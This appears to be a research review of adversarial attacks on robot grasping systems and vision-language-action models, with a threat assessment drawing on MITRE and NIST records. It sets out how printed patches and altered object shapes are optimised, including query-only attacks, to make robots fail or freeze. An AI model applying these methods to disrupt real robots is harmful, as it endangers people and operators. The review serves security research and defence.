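|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 8.2 N | 0 N | 8.2 N |
| 1 cm | 8.2 N | 12.3 N | 12.3 N |
| 2 cm | 8.2 N | 24.5 N | 24.5 N |
| 4 cm | 8.2 N | 49.0 N | 49.0 N |

Moving the centre of mass by two centimetres triples the required force, so the robot can lift only a third as much, even though the object weighs the same and the fingers touch it in the same places. Real pads would need somewhat more force than the table shows, because the same friction has to both carry the weight and resist the rotation.

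The second target is the stability margin. All the wrenches that the fingers can supply form a region in six dimensions, and the margin is the distance from zero to the nearest edge of that region. It measures the smallest push or twist, in the worst direction, that the grip could not resist. Tilting the surface under a fingertip changes the directions in which the finger can push, which can bring an edge closer to zero. AdvGrasp combines the two targets by looking for the shape that would

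minimise: (lift capability) + λ₁·(stability margin) + λ₂·(roughness)

The roughness term keeps the surface smooth enough to look natural. The search surrounds the object with a box, places control points on the box's faces and moves them to bend the shape inside. It tries random movements and mostly keeps those that help. It then halves the spacing between the points and repeats, for five rounds in all. The search doesn't need access to any neural network, but it needs a model of the object and the exact grip.

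### Twenty objects in simulation

Wang, Han and colleagues tested AdvGrasp on 20 objects, including a cracker box, a banana, a computer mouse and a toy airplane. For each object they generated ten two-finger grips and five three-finger grips, and kept those that lifted the original object in simulation. They counted a grip as failed if the object slipped more than two centimetres or turned more than 10 degrees.

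They used three measures: the smallest grip force that holds 1 kg, the largest mass the gripper can lift at 50 N per finger, and the largest outside push a 1 kg object can withstand. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual objects.

| Measure | Fingers | Original shapes | Altered shapes | Objects made harder to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest grip force | 2 | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 14 of 20 |
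| Smallest grip force | 3 | 11.8 N | 19.9 N | 16 of 20 |
| Largest mass | 2 | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 16 of 20 |
| Largest mass | 3 | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg | 20 of 20 |
| Largest push | 2 | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 16 of 20 |
| Largest push | 3 | 43.0 N | 27.4 N | 16 of 20 |

The attack usually worked, sometimes with large effects. A two-finger grip on the computer mouse withstood a push of 25 N before the attack and only 1 N after it. The force needed to hold a knife rose from 10 N to 40 N.

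The attack backfired on several objects. With two fingers, the altered toy airplane needed 15 N of grip force instead of 29 N, the camel figure 10 N instead of 16 N, and the shampoo bottle 14 N instead of 22 N. The mustard bottle, bowl and racquetball also became slightly easier to hold. With three fingers, the altered marker pen withstood a push of 40 N, up from 15 N. A version that targeted only lift capability did better on two-finger grip force, making 18 of the 20 objects harder to hold. Attacking lift and stability together therefore seems to involve a trade-off, and the formulas do not always predict the simulator's results.

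The individual figures need some caution because the measures are not very consistent with each other. The altered airplane needed the full 50 N to hold 1 kg in a three-finger grip, yet in the mass test the gripper lifted 2 kg at 50 N per finger. The simulator's resistance to twisting is also doubtful. Wang, Han and colleagues set γ to 0.3. If that is in metres, as their formula implies, two fingertips squeezing with 10 N could hold a 1 kg object whose centre of mass was 60 centimetres to one side, which no ordinary fingertips could do. Off-centre weight may therefore matter more on a real robot than it did in the benchmark.

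The altered shapes reduce the margin for error, but a robot can still lift the objects. At 50 N per finger, the grippers could lift any of the altered objects at weights up to at least 1.5 kg, which is more than most things of that size weigh. If a robot squeezes harder than necessary, the change would often not affect its grasp. Grasps on fragile objects are more likely to fail, because the robot has to hold them lightly.

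### Two printed objects on a real robot

Wang, Han and colleagues printed the original and altered versions of two objects, a soup can and a lotion bottle. They hollowed out the prints and added lead balls to bring each to 1 kg. A two-finger gripper squeezed the bottles with 30 N and the cans with 20 N. It lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions.

This shows that the effect can persist outside the simulator, but the test was narrow. In simulation, the bottle needed an average of 28 N before the attack and 33 N after it, while the can needed an average of 16 N before and 32 N after. The test forces lay between those values, where a difference was most likely to appear. The position of the lead balls also affects the centre of mass, which the team does not describe measuring, so the shape may not account for the whole difference.

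A more basic limit is that the robot used the same grip on both versions of the can. If it had looked at the altered can again, it might have chosen a different grip and lifted it without trouble. AdvGrasp is therefore most relevant to robots that repeat a stored grip on parts they assume are identical, as many factory robots do. For robots that plan each grip from a new image, the less subtle shapes of Wang, Tseng and colleagues are a more relevant test because they are meant to leave the planner few good grips.

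### Does fooling the score spoil the grasp?

Wang, Han and colleagues developed AdvGrasp partly as a reply to Alharthi and Brandão. They argue that an attack on a quality network targets a prediction, and that some robots do not use such a network. The network's scores can also be wrong without any attack. They show one case in which a grip with a high GraspNet score failed and a grip with a low score succeeded.

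The results for QFAAP partly support them. It changed the scores in every frame that contained a hand, but the robot picked up objects almost as reliably, succeeding in 80% of attempts with hands present and 81% without. The altered scores changed which object the robot chose, and the new choice was usually just as easy to grasp.

The same experiment shows why the objection goes too far. Changing only the scores reduced collisions with hands from 62% to 16%, so an attacker who controlled the scores could presumably increase collisions. A robot that reaches for the wrong object, or towards a person, has failed even if its grip is perfect. Score attacks therefore matter most when the robot has to choose the right target, and least when it has one object in front of it and several good ways to hold it.

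A network can also fail to detect a bad grip. Wang, Han and colleagues tested PointNetGPD, a network that evaluates a grip from the shape of the surface around the fingers, on grips of their altered objects. Most of these grips failed in simulation, but PointNetGPD did not reliably classify them as bad. Its input covers only the area near the contact points, so it cannot detect that the centre of mass has moved. A robot that relied on it to check its grips would still attempt the lift.

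## What do patches do to robots controlled by vision-language-action models?

In simulation, a patch covering about 5% of the camera image can stop a robot from finishing almost any task if the attacker designed the patch using the same vision-language-action model that controls the robot. Patches designed using other models are usually less effective, and their effect varies widely. Few tests have used real robots, and most were small, but the most careful one found a large effect.

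### One network in a closed loop

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design of a vision-language-action model in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A vision encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A language encoder turns the words of the instruction into embeddings too, and a large language model combines the two into an action. Unlike the grasping robots described above, a vision-language-action model has no separate stages for choosing a grip and planning the arm's movement.

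OpenVLA, the usual target of these attacks, outputs seven numbers at each step: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. It does not output an object label or a ranked list of grips that other software could check before the arm moves.

The robot carries out the action, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write this loop as

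aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

where xₜ is the picture at step t, l is the instruction, aₜ is the action, sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and T is the physics that produces the next state. The next picture shows that new state, so a wrong movement changes what the camera sees.

This feedback normally helps the robot. If the gripper drifts left, the next picture shows the drift and the model can steer back. A patch that stays in view can push the output the same way at every step and weaken the correction. Suppose a patch adds 2 millimetres of sideways error per step. If the model still corrects a fifth of its error at each step, the error levels off at 10 millimetres, which many grips would tolerate. If the patch stops the correction entirely, the error reaches 100 millimetres after 50 steps and 400 millimetres after 200.

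### Patches designed with full knowledge of the model

*Manipulation Facing Threats* (September 2024) tested adversarial patches, among other visual threats, on vision-language-action models. Two months later, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) used full knowledge of a model's weights to design patches specifically to disrupt a robot's movements.

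OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and picks one. Pushing it into a neighbouring bin makes it technically wrong but hardly changes the movement. The team's first attack, UADA, therefore pushes each output as far from the correct value as possible. For each movement, it looks for the patch that would

minimise: (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₂₅₆v₂₅₆ − v_far)²

where p is the model's probability for a bin, v is the bin's value, and v_far is whichever end of the range lies farther from the correct value. A second attack, UPA, turns the gripper away from its correct direction. A third, TMA, is targeted and trains the patch to produce a chosen value, which was zero in the experiments.

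The team tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each, such as putting a soup can in a basket. Each patch covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image and did not hide the objects or the robot. Unless stated otherwise, results are task success rates averaged over the four suites, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its runs without a patch and 71.7% with a patch of random noise. Success fell to 10% with UPA and to zero with the strongest version of UADA. An ordinary misclassification attack, which lowers the probability of the correct bin, also cut success to less than 1%. The special objectives therefore added almost nothing to the attack's effect when the attacker knew the model and had recordings of similar tasks.

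UADA's advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues (2024) designed patches on the original OpenVLA, which had learned from recordings of real robots, and tested them on versions fine-tuned for LIBERO. UADA still reduced the success rate to zero, compared with 21% to 26% for the misclassification patches and 29% for UPA. They call this the "physical" setup, but these tests also ran in simulation.

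They also measured the average error in each movement as a share of the largest possible error. The misclassification patch aimed at the three position values caused an average error of 11%, and the robot failed in 99.5% of runs. UPA caused a larger average error of 14.5%, but the robot failed less often, in 90% of runs. Modest errors at each step can evidently ruin a whole run, and whether they stay in the same direction may matter more than their average size.

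### Seeing only the start of a run

The 2024 attacks used recordings of complete runs. Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could design a patch after seeing only the first 10 to 40 frames. The attacker still needs inside information about the model, including its attention, which measures how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each part of the image.

The method places the patch where the model's attention is highest in the last frame seen. It then optimises the pattern to move the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. To bend the path, the software samples 100 possible directions of travel, finds the one that would bend it most sharply, and adjusts the pattern to steer the predicted movement that way.

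The patch measured 42 by 42 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. A patch designed using 30 frames reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 19%, compared with 41% for UADA under the same restriction. A patch designed using only 10 frames reduced it to 41%. On Hume, which has a different architecture, patches designed on that model using 30 frames reduced the success rate to 16%.

These figures are harder to interpret than those from 2024 because the team reports neither clean success rates nor a random-patch control in simulation. In one comparison, UADA made only 12% of runs fail on the suite of long tasks. In the 2024 experiments, OpenVLA failed 46% of those tasks without any patch, so the two studies probably counted runs differently.

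The attack was weakest on the suite that varies object positions. Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to short, tightly constrained movements, which let the robot correct small deviations before the task ends. Longer tasks leave more time for errors to build up.

Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, and the attacker would then have to print and place it, by which time many runs might be over. An attacker could wait for the robot to repeat the task, but could then also record a complete run instead of using only the early frames. The restriction to early frames therefore matters most for tasks that the robot performs only once.

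### Knowing only the encoders

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), from Xu and colleagues, needs the weights of the encoders but not those of the large language model or any details of the robot arm. Its objective has two parts. It looks for the patch that would

maximise: 0.8·C + 0.2·A

where C measures how far the patch moves the image embeddings from their original values, and A measures how much it changes the match between image and instruction:

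A = average over i and j of |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ)|

Here pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the embeddings of one image square before and after the attack, wⱼ is the embedding of one word, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Most of the weight is on changing the image itself. Raising that weight made the attack stronger against π0, which generates continuous movements instead of choosing bins. OpenVLA failed at every setting.

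The team tested 50-by-50-pixel patches on LIBERO, with 500 runs per suite, and repeated the experiment three times. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with an improved method. The last column shows results for patches designed on the model the victim was fine-tuned from.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | EDPA on victim's encoders | EDPA on base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% | 25% |
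| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% | 70% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% | 76% |

The random patch did much more harm to OpenVLA here than in the 2024 experiments, where it lowered its success by only 5 percentage points. In the last column, an attacker with only the base model reduced π0's success by 9 points, but a random patch reduced it by 5, so the attack added only about 4 points.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image because they could not work out how one patch would look from both cameras. The results for these two models therefore better represent an attacker who can edit both video streams than one who puts a sticker on the table.

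Many of the optimised patches looked like parts of a robot arm, as Wang and colleagues (2024) had also noticed. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is in nearly every training picture. They try to fix this by retraining the encoder on patched images. They suggest that π0 was more resistant because its early training included wrist-camera pictures, but the models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

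### Learning from the model's answers

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a patch attack that can work without access to the victim model's weights. The attacker submits pictures and instructions to the model and sees only the actions it returns. The patch is also meant to look like an ordinary picture.

DURA starts from a harmless image, adds noise to it and removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. At each stage of this process it updates a compressed version of the picture, z:

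z ← denoise(0.8·z + 0.2·z_clean) − s·g

The z_clean term pulls the picture back towards the harmless original. The direction g is the one that most increases the difference between the robot's action and the action the attacker wants, and s is the step size. With access to the weights, the attacker computes g by backpropagation. Without them, the attacker tries many random changes ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and estimates

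g ≈ average over k of (Lₖ − b)·c·εₖ

where Lₖ is the difference from the desired action after the kth change, b is a baseline that reduces random variation in the estimate, and c depends on the noise level. Changes that bring the robot closer to the desired action pull the patch their way, and the rest push it away.

On LIBERO, the team compared DURA with an ordinary picture in the same position, a better control for a natural-looking patch than random noise. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that represents movements as tokens.

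| Victim | No patch | Ordinary picture | DURA with weights | DURA with answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 61% | 0% | 14% |
| π0-FAST | 86% | 79% | 0% | 0% |

When the team queried the original OpenVLA and used the patch on versions fine-tuned for LIBERO, the success rate was 21%. In a test with access to the model's weights, run on one suite, a patch covering 2% of the image made the robot fail 77% of the time, and one covering 5% did so 99% of the time.

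The results without weights are the strongest simulated evidence of an attack on a model whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, but each patch took about 205,000 queries (100 updates with 2,048 queries each). Recent attacks on image classifiers need only about 1,000. With 128 queries per update, only 49% of runs failed. A company could prevent this kind of search by selling its robot without public access to the model, or could notice the search if it does offer access.

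DURA's patch scores better than earlier patches on six measures of image quality, such as the smoothness of its edges. These scores are the evidence that the patch looks natural, but they do not establish whether a person working beside the robot would overlook it.

### Patches designed on a different model

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used OpenVLA as a surrogate and looked for one patch that would work on many models, tasks and positions in the image. They looked for the patch that would

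maximise: D + 10·C + A + 0.5·M

D is the size of the change in the image features, and C rewards changes that turn the features away from their original direction. A rewards the patch for drawing attention from important words in the instruction. M makes the patch's features resemble general command words such as "put" or "left" and differ from the actual instruction. Before each set of updates, the software adds faint noise that partly cancels the patch's effect, so the patch has to work despite the noise.

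The first two terms seem to account for nearly all of the attack's effect. Without them, the success rate of one group of victims rose from 62% to 86%. Removing A, M or the faint noise changed that rate by no more than 2 percentage points, which could be chance in a test of 400 runs.

The patch again measured 50 by 50 pixels, and the team ran 100 LIBERO trials per suite. They designed one version of the patch using an OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO and another using the original model, which was trained on real recordings.

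| Victim | No patch | Patch from fine-tuned OpenVLA | Patch from original OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98% | 6% | 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97% | 44% | 62% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 84% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a close relative of the surrogate, while π0 has a different design and training data. Lu and colleagues tested random noise only on the surrogate, so it is unclear how much of the small effect on π0 came from the pattern. The drop of 6 to 9 points is only slightly larger than the 5 points that Xu and colleagues measured with a random patch.

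*One Patch, Many Policies* shows that π0 is more exposed than these results suggest. It used FastWAM as the surrogate. FastWAM is a world action model, a type of robot controller that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. The attack maximises

1 − cos(H_patched, H_clean)

where H is the set of 32 internal vectors that the model is about to convert into movements. A second version of the attack measures the total change in H instead of only its change in direction, and gave similar results.

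The patch is a square 25 centimetres wide, placed under an object the robot has to pick up. The software calculates how the same patch would look from the main camera and the wrist camera, including where objects hide it, so the attack does not need separate patches as EDPA does. The researchers designed the patch using the long tasks and ran each model 400 times across all four suites. The table shows the direction-based version.

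| Victim | No patch | Random patch under object | Optimised patch under object | Optimised patch at centre of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 96% | 62% | 33% | 78% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% | 81% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% | 75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% | 78% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 26% | 51% |

LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world action models. The attack used no information from the other four models, yet it worked better on π0 than on the surrogate. Comparison with random patches shows that the pattern mattered on all five models, but on FastWAM more than half of the total loss came from putting any patch under the object. A random patch there did more harm to FastWAM than an optimised patch at the centre of the table.

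The researchers also used FastWAM to redesign Lu and colleagues' patch and placed it under the object. This cut π0's success rate to 49%, compared with 84% to 86% in the original tests. The surrogate and the patch's size and position can therefore matter as much as the objective, so an attacker who copies a published method may get a much better or worse result than the paper reports.

### What happened on real robots

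EDPA has results only from simulation. The other five attacks were also tested with printed patches, and the tests for four of them are described in enough detail to compare.

| Attack | Robot task | Runs with patch | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA, Wang and colleagues (2024) | Grasping, placing and manipulating | 100 in total | Not reported | About 57% |
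| Universal patch, Lu and colleagues | Grasping, placing and manipulating | 3 per task | No rate reported | 0% |
| Early-frame patch, Wang and colleagues (2026) | Put a bottle in a pot | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| Early-frame patch, same team | Move a toy tiger between bowls | 50 | 58% | 8% |
| DURA, Han and colleagues | Put bread in a basket | Not reported | No rate reported | Arm froze or moved wrongly |

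The early-frame patch provides the best evidence, because the team ran 50 trials per task both with and without it. OpenVLA controlled the arm, and the printed patch, 18 centimetres wide, was mounted on a rigid support facing an overhead camera. Chance cannot plausibly explain drops of 60 and 50 points. None of the tests in the table included a random printed patch, so some of the drop may come from putting any large, colourful square in view. In simulation, a random patch reduced OpenVLA's performance by at most 22 points, so this is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

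Wang and colleagues (2024) report a much weaker result, an attack success rate of just over 43%. OpenVLA fails some tasks without any attack, and they do not say how often their robot did, so the patch may have caused considerably fewer of these failures than they counted.

That patch had reduced success to zero in simulation. Lu and colleagues suggest that real attacks are harder because the scenes are more cluttered, the images are noisier and more blurred, and the robot's motion smoothing can dampen the effect of some wrong commands. The early-frame attack, however, was at least as effective on the real robot as in simulation, where it left OpenVLA with 19% success. The 2024 team used a general patch not adapted to the robot's surroundings, while the early-frame method fits each patch to the scene the camera sees and chooses its position. These differences in method may explain more of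 the gap in results than printing does.

*One Patch, Many Policies* gives the detailed results of its real-robot tests only in a supplement. So the clearest real-robot evidence for models the attacker could not inspect is the small test by Lu and colleagues, in which the robot failed in every run with the patch.

### Making a robot fail and making it obey

Most of these attacks are untargeted, so they only need to make the robot fail its task. TMA was targeted, but Wang and colleagues (2024) judged it mainly by how often the robot failed, which does not show whether an attacker steered it to a chosen action. They did find that larger patches brought the model's outputs closer to the target, and that the arm moved less along the attacked axis.

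Han and colleagues measured steering directly, as the share of steps in which the robot did what the attacker wanted. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, this share was 82% when the attacker knew the model's weights, 67% when the attacker saw only its outputs, and 25% with no patch. They conclude that the optimised pattern, and not just the presence of a patch, caused the robot to freeze. The comparison does not establish this, because they did not report the share for an ordinary picture, which might also disrupt the robot and make it stop more often.

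The test on a real robot provides better evidence of control. The arm stopped when the printed patch was in view, resumed when the patch was removed, and stopped again when it was put back. The attack also made the arm move forward wrongly. However, the demonstration involved only one task, and freezing is probably one of the easiest behaviours to induce.

*One Patch, Many Policies* tests whether an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles. In six simulated tasks with two objects to move, the researchers shifted the patch from under the first object to under the second without changing its pattern. Across the five models, the robot completed the task in only 2% to 3% of runs. In 87% to 90% of the failures, it had still moved the first object correctly. The attack had never used four of the five models, so this is good evidence that an attacker can choose the target object without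 inspecting the victim model. Moving the patch does not let the attacker control what the arm does when it reaches that object.

There is less evidence that patches can steer a robot towards a chosen movement when the attacker cannot inspect the model. DURA did this in simulation, but only after submitting a very large number of queries. The patches that transferred without queries were designed to disrupt the robot's work, and none of the six attacks made a robot complete a different task chosen by the attacker.

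## How serious is the threat to systems in use?

Laboratory tests show that these attacks can work, but the main official catalogues of attacks on AI contain no confirmed case of an optimised pattern misleading a working satellite-imaging system or robot. How much that should reassure an operator depends on how hard it is to get the necessary access and whether an attacker who has it could do the same damage more easily by other means.

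### Access to the image files

A digital attack on satellite imagery requires access to the files between the sensor and the model, as Mei, Lian and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023). Someone with that access can often falsify the result more simply. To hide a new clearing, they could paste last year's image of the forest over it. This takes no knowledge of the classifier and misleads anyone who opens the file, whereas a faint perturbation leaves the clearing visible. If the attacker has access to the finished map, changing the label is easier still.

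An intruder might also be able to replace the model. In 2023, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software registries exposed on the internet, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE. The registries held more than 1,000 different AI models, and about 70% of the registries let outsiders change their contents.

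A perturbation is still the better choice when the attacker controls the incoming images but not the map. It also preserves every real change in the scene, whereas an old picture pasted over a new one brings back last year's crops and roads, which an analyst might notice. If someone does investigate, the wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake by the classifier.

Operators can use a cryptographic hash to detect both kinds of tampering. The hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one pixel does. It can only detect changes made after it was computed, so operators should compute it as early as possible. Sentinel-2 images are free to download, so a user who suspects tampering can also compare a file with another copy.

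An attacker who can alter a robot's camera feed may be on the same network as its motor controls, and could then send false commands directly. The closest documented parallel is a face recognition case in China. According to MITRE, two people hijacked the camera input to a Shanghai tax office's identity check and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. MITRE does not mention an optimised perturbation in its description of the case.

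### Access to the ground or the workspace

MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* notes that an attacker can also influence a model through access to the place where its data is collected. For satellites, that access is often lawful because the attacker, such as a farmer, a logging company or an army, already controls the land it wants to misrepresent. The attack is difficult because the pattern could need to cover many hectares at Sentinel-2's resolution.

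A robot's workspace is usually private, but an attacker may not have to enter it. A supplier could print a pattern on a product's packaging, and warehouse staff would then put the package in front of the robot. An employee has easier options, such as smearing the camera lens, but maintenance staff know how to recognise a dirty lens. A patterned box might cause failures for weeks before anyone identified it as the cause.

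### What open models give away

Mei and colleagues consider white-box attacks hard to use in practice because they require so much information about the victim model, but public models can supply some of that information. MITRE observes that organisations often train an open architecture further on their own data. An attacker who knows the architecture can therefore build a more realistic surrogate model. If the public files include parts of the model in use, the attacker can design adversarial examples directly on those parts.

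Patches designed on the public base version of OpenVLA also disrupted its fine-tuned versions, but the same approach did little harm to π0. Access to a public base model therefore helps an attacker but doesn't guarantee success. There is less evidence on how well attacks designed on a base geospatial model work on its adapted versions.

Attackers can sometimes obtain a model's weights even if they are unpublished. In 2025, the security company Skyld recovered image models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were encrypted on disk, but the app has to decrypt a model before running it, and Skyld captured the decrypted copies, according to MITRE. Anyone who buys a robot that runs its model on board may be able to do the same.

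Buying the robot also lets an attacker test an attack repeatedly. They can print a patch, watch what the arm does and adjust the design, with no company server recording the attempts. The DURA attack needed about 205,000 queries, which a robot that could process ten a second would get through in under six hours. An attacker on the ground can't do this with a classifier that a mapping agency keeps on its own servers. They can download a satellite image to see how their pattern came out, but they can test it only on surrogate models.

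The table compares the access each attack requires with the most realistic test so far.

| Attack | Access needed | Most realistic test so far | Not yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered satellite image | Ability to change files before classification, plus a surrogate or query access | Transfer and query attacks on public image collections | Success against an agency's private model and its routine checks |
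| Pattern on the ground | Control of a large site | Simulation using the measured reflectance of real paints | Any test photographed from orbit |
| Printed patch on or near a vehicle | The vehicle or its parking place, plus a good surrogate | Three real cars filmed from 40 to 60 metres, with the detector's weights known | Hiding a vehicle from a satellite or from an unknown detector in use |
| Altered robot camera feed | The link between camera and computer | A protective patch inserted into a real robot's images, with the weights known | A hostile version on a robot at work |
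| Altered object shape | Ability to place an object in the robot's path | 3D-printed objects on real robot arms | Ordinary-looking goods that defeat a warehouse robot planning its own grips |
| Printed patch against a vision-language-action model | The camera's field of view, plus the model or a close relative | 50 runs on each of two real tasks, with inside knowledge of the model | Making a real robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker |

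### Which errors would someone catch?

Operators tend to review alarms, so a person will probably look at a false report of a clearing, but a clearing that the model misses produces no alarm. Human review therefore protects better against false alarms than against concealment, unless reviewers also check a random sample of places where the model found nothing.

Forest monitoring systems have an advantage because they image the same area repeatedly. The best pattern in the 2018 simulation fooled the classifier 53% of the time. If each new image were an independent trial at that rate, the chance of fooling the classifier five times in a row would be about 4%. The real chance would be higher, because a pattern that works on one image will often work on the next. Even a short delay can help an illegal logger, since authorities may still be able to use a late alert to impose a fine, but the trees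 will already have been cut.

Attacks on the classifiers that check farm subsidy claims would cause serious losses only if many farmers used them. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 fields, 200 farmers have declared the wrong crop, and the classifier catches 90% of them. Twenty escape without any attack. If one more farmer cheats and uses a perfect attack, 21 escape. That farmer's risk of being caught falls from 90% to zero, but the agency's losses hardly change. If many farmers copied the method, inspectors who visit a random sample of fields would start to notice.

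In disaster mapping, a second image may come too late to correct a false damage map, which could send rescue teams to the wrong district within hours. However, an attacker cannot lay out a ground pattern in advance for an unexpected earthquake, so they would already need access to the image-processing system. Few people outside a war would have a reason to do this, and teams on the ground would soon report the mistake.

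Military surveillance gives attackers the strongest motive. Armed forces control their own bases, can afford large adversarial patterns, and may save an aircraft by hiding it for a single day. But attacks are harder because the other side's models are usually secret and analysts may inspect important images. When a missile uses a camera to recognise its target, no analyst checks the images in the last seconds of flight, so an error could cause the missile to destroy the wrong object or miss the intended one.

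A warehouse can catch many picking errors with equipment that does not rely on image recognition. A gripper that closes completely has missed the object, a force sensor can register a slip, and a barcode scan can identify the wrong item. But force readings alone cannot distinguish two bottles of similar shape and weight. One wrong item costs little, so the greater danger is a pattern that repeatedly stops robots at many sites running the same model.

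A force sensor reacts only after the robot has touched someone. If an arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and takes a tenth of a second to stop, it travels about 2.5 centimetres after contact. At one metre per second it travels about 10 centimetres. Low speed and limited force can make such a collision tolerable whatever caused it, but they offer much less protection if the robot is holding a knife or a hot drink.

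### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known case of apparent deception of machine vision involves car tyres. A satellite image from August 2023 shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of military AI that when tyres are put on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

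The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as confirmation of Russia's motive. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) reported only that confusing such weapons was the likely aim. The cautious version fits Moore's quoted words better, since they describe an effect on computer vision and give no evidence about Russian intentions. Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*

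It is also unclear whether the tyres were meant to fool neural networks. Ukraine's Storm Shadow missiles find their targets by comparing infrared camera images with stored data. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggested that tyres might disrupt that comparison by breaking up the aircraft's heat signature. There is no public evidence that anyone used a model to choose where to put the tyres or measured how well they worked. The tyres did not save aircraft during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. SlashGear attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack.

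Russia has used other visual tricks, such as painting silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2. A submarine silhouette with a fake sail (the tower on top of the hull) appeared at a naval base. Russia also painted large dark areas on Black Sea Fleet warships with infrared-suppressing paint, probably to break up their outlines, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

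The painted silhouettes are decoys, which create false targets. The ship paint is camouflage, which makes a real target harder for people and machines to recognise. An adversarial patch differs from both because its designer optimises it against a model. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* groups printed adversarial patterns, disguises and decoys together. This grouping is convenient for a security team listing possible threats, but counting all of them as adversarial attacks would make optimised patterns seem far more common than the evidence supports.

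The tyres might belong under another heading, MITRE's *Manual Modification*, which covers changes that an attacker makes by hand to features the model probably relies on, sometimes by trial and error. We cannot tell from photographs, because an attacker could use a surrogate model to choose the best positions for ordinary tyres, and from above they would look the same as tyres placed by guesswork.

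### What official records contain

The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue has 68 case studies. MITRE classes 18 as incidents and the other 50 as exercises, in which researchers or security teams tested a system. None of the 68 concerns overhead images or robots. Many of the recent ones involve chatbots and software agents.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), takes its real-world cases of misled models from face recognition, phishing websites and malware detection. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The taxonomy also includes a man who wore wigs to claim unemployment benefits under stolen identities. According to MITRE, he wore the same wig in his selfie and in the photo on a forged driving licence. The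 software seems to have matched the two faces correctly, so the case is more a failure of document checking than an attack on the vision model.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a commercial detector of phishing websites. It identifies 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, and showed no sign of using optimisation.

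That sample may understate how often attackers use optimised attacks, because it includes only pages about which the classifier was unsure. A successful optimised attack can make a classifier confidently wrong, and the sample would have missed such a page. The finding therefore shows that attackers use simple methods, but it is weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones.

US defence bodies take the subject seriously enough to fund work on it. The National Security Agency funds D3FEND, a MITRE database of defences that also lists these physical attack techniques, and the research agency DARPA has run a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Neither project is evidence that an attack has taken place. NIST's taxonomy does not set an acceptable level of risk for operators, because that depends on the application.

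### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Catalogues can include only attacks that someone noticed, understood and disclosed. An attack that makes a classifier mislabel a forest or a robot drop a box can look like an ordinary error. An investigator would probably need both the pattern and the model to prove that the pattern was optimised to fool it. Armed forces have reason to keep secret what fooled their sensors, and companies may prefer not to disclose weaknesses in their robots.

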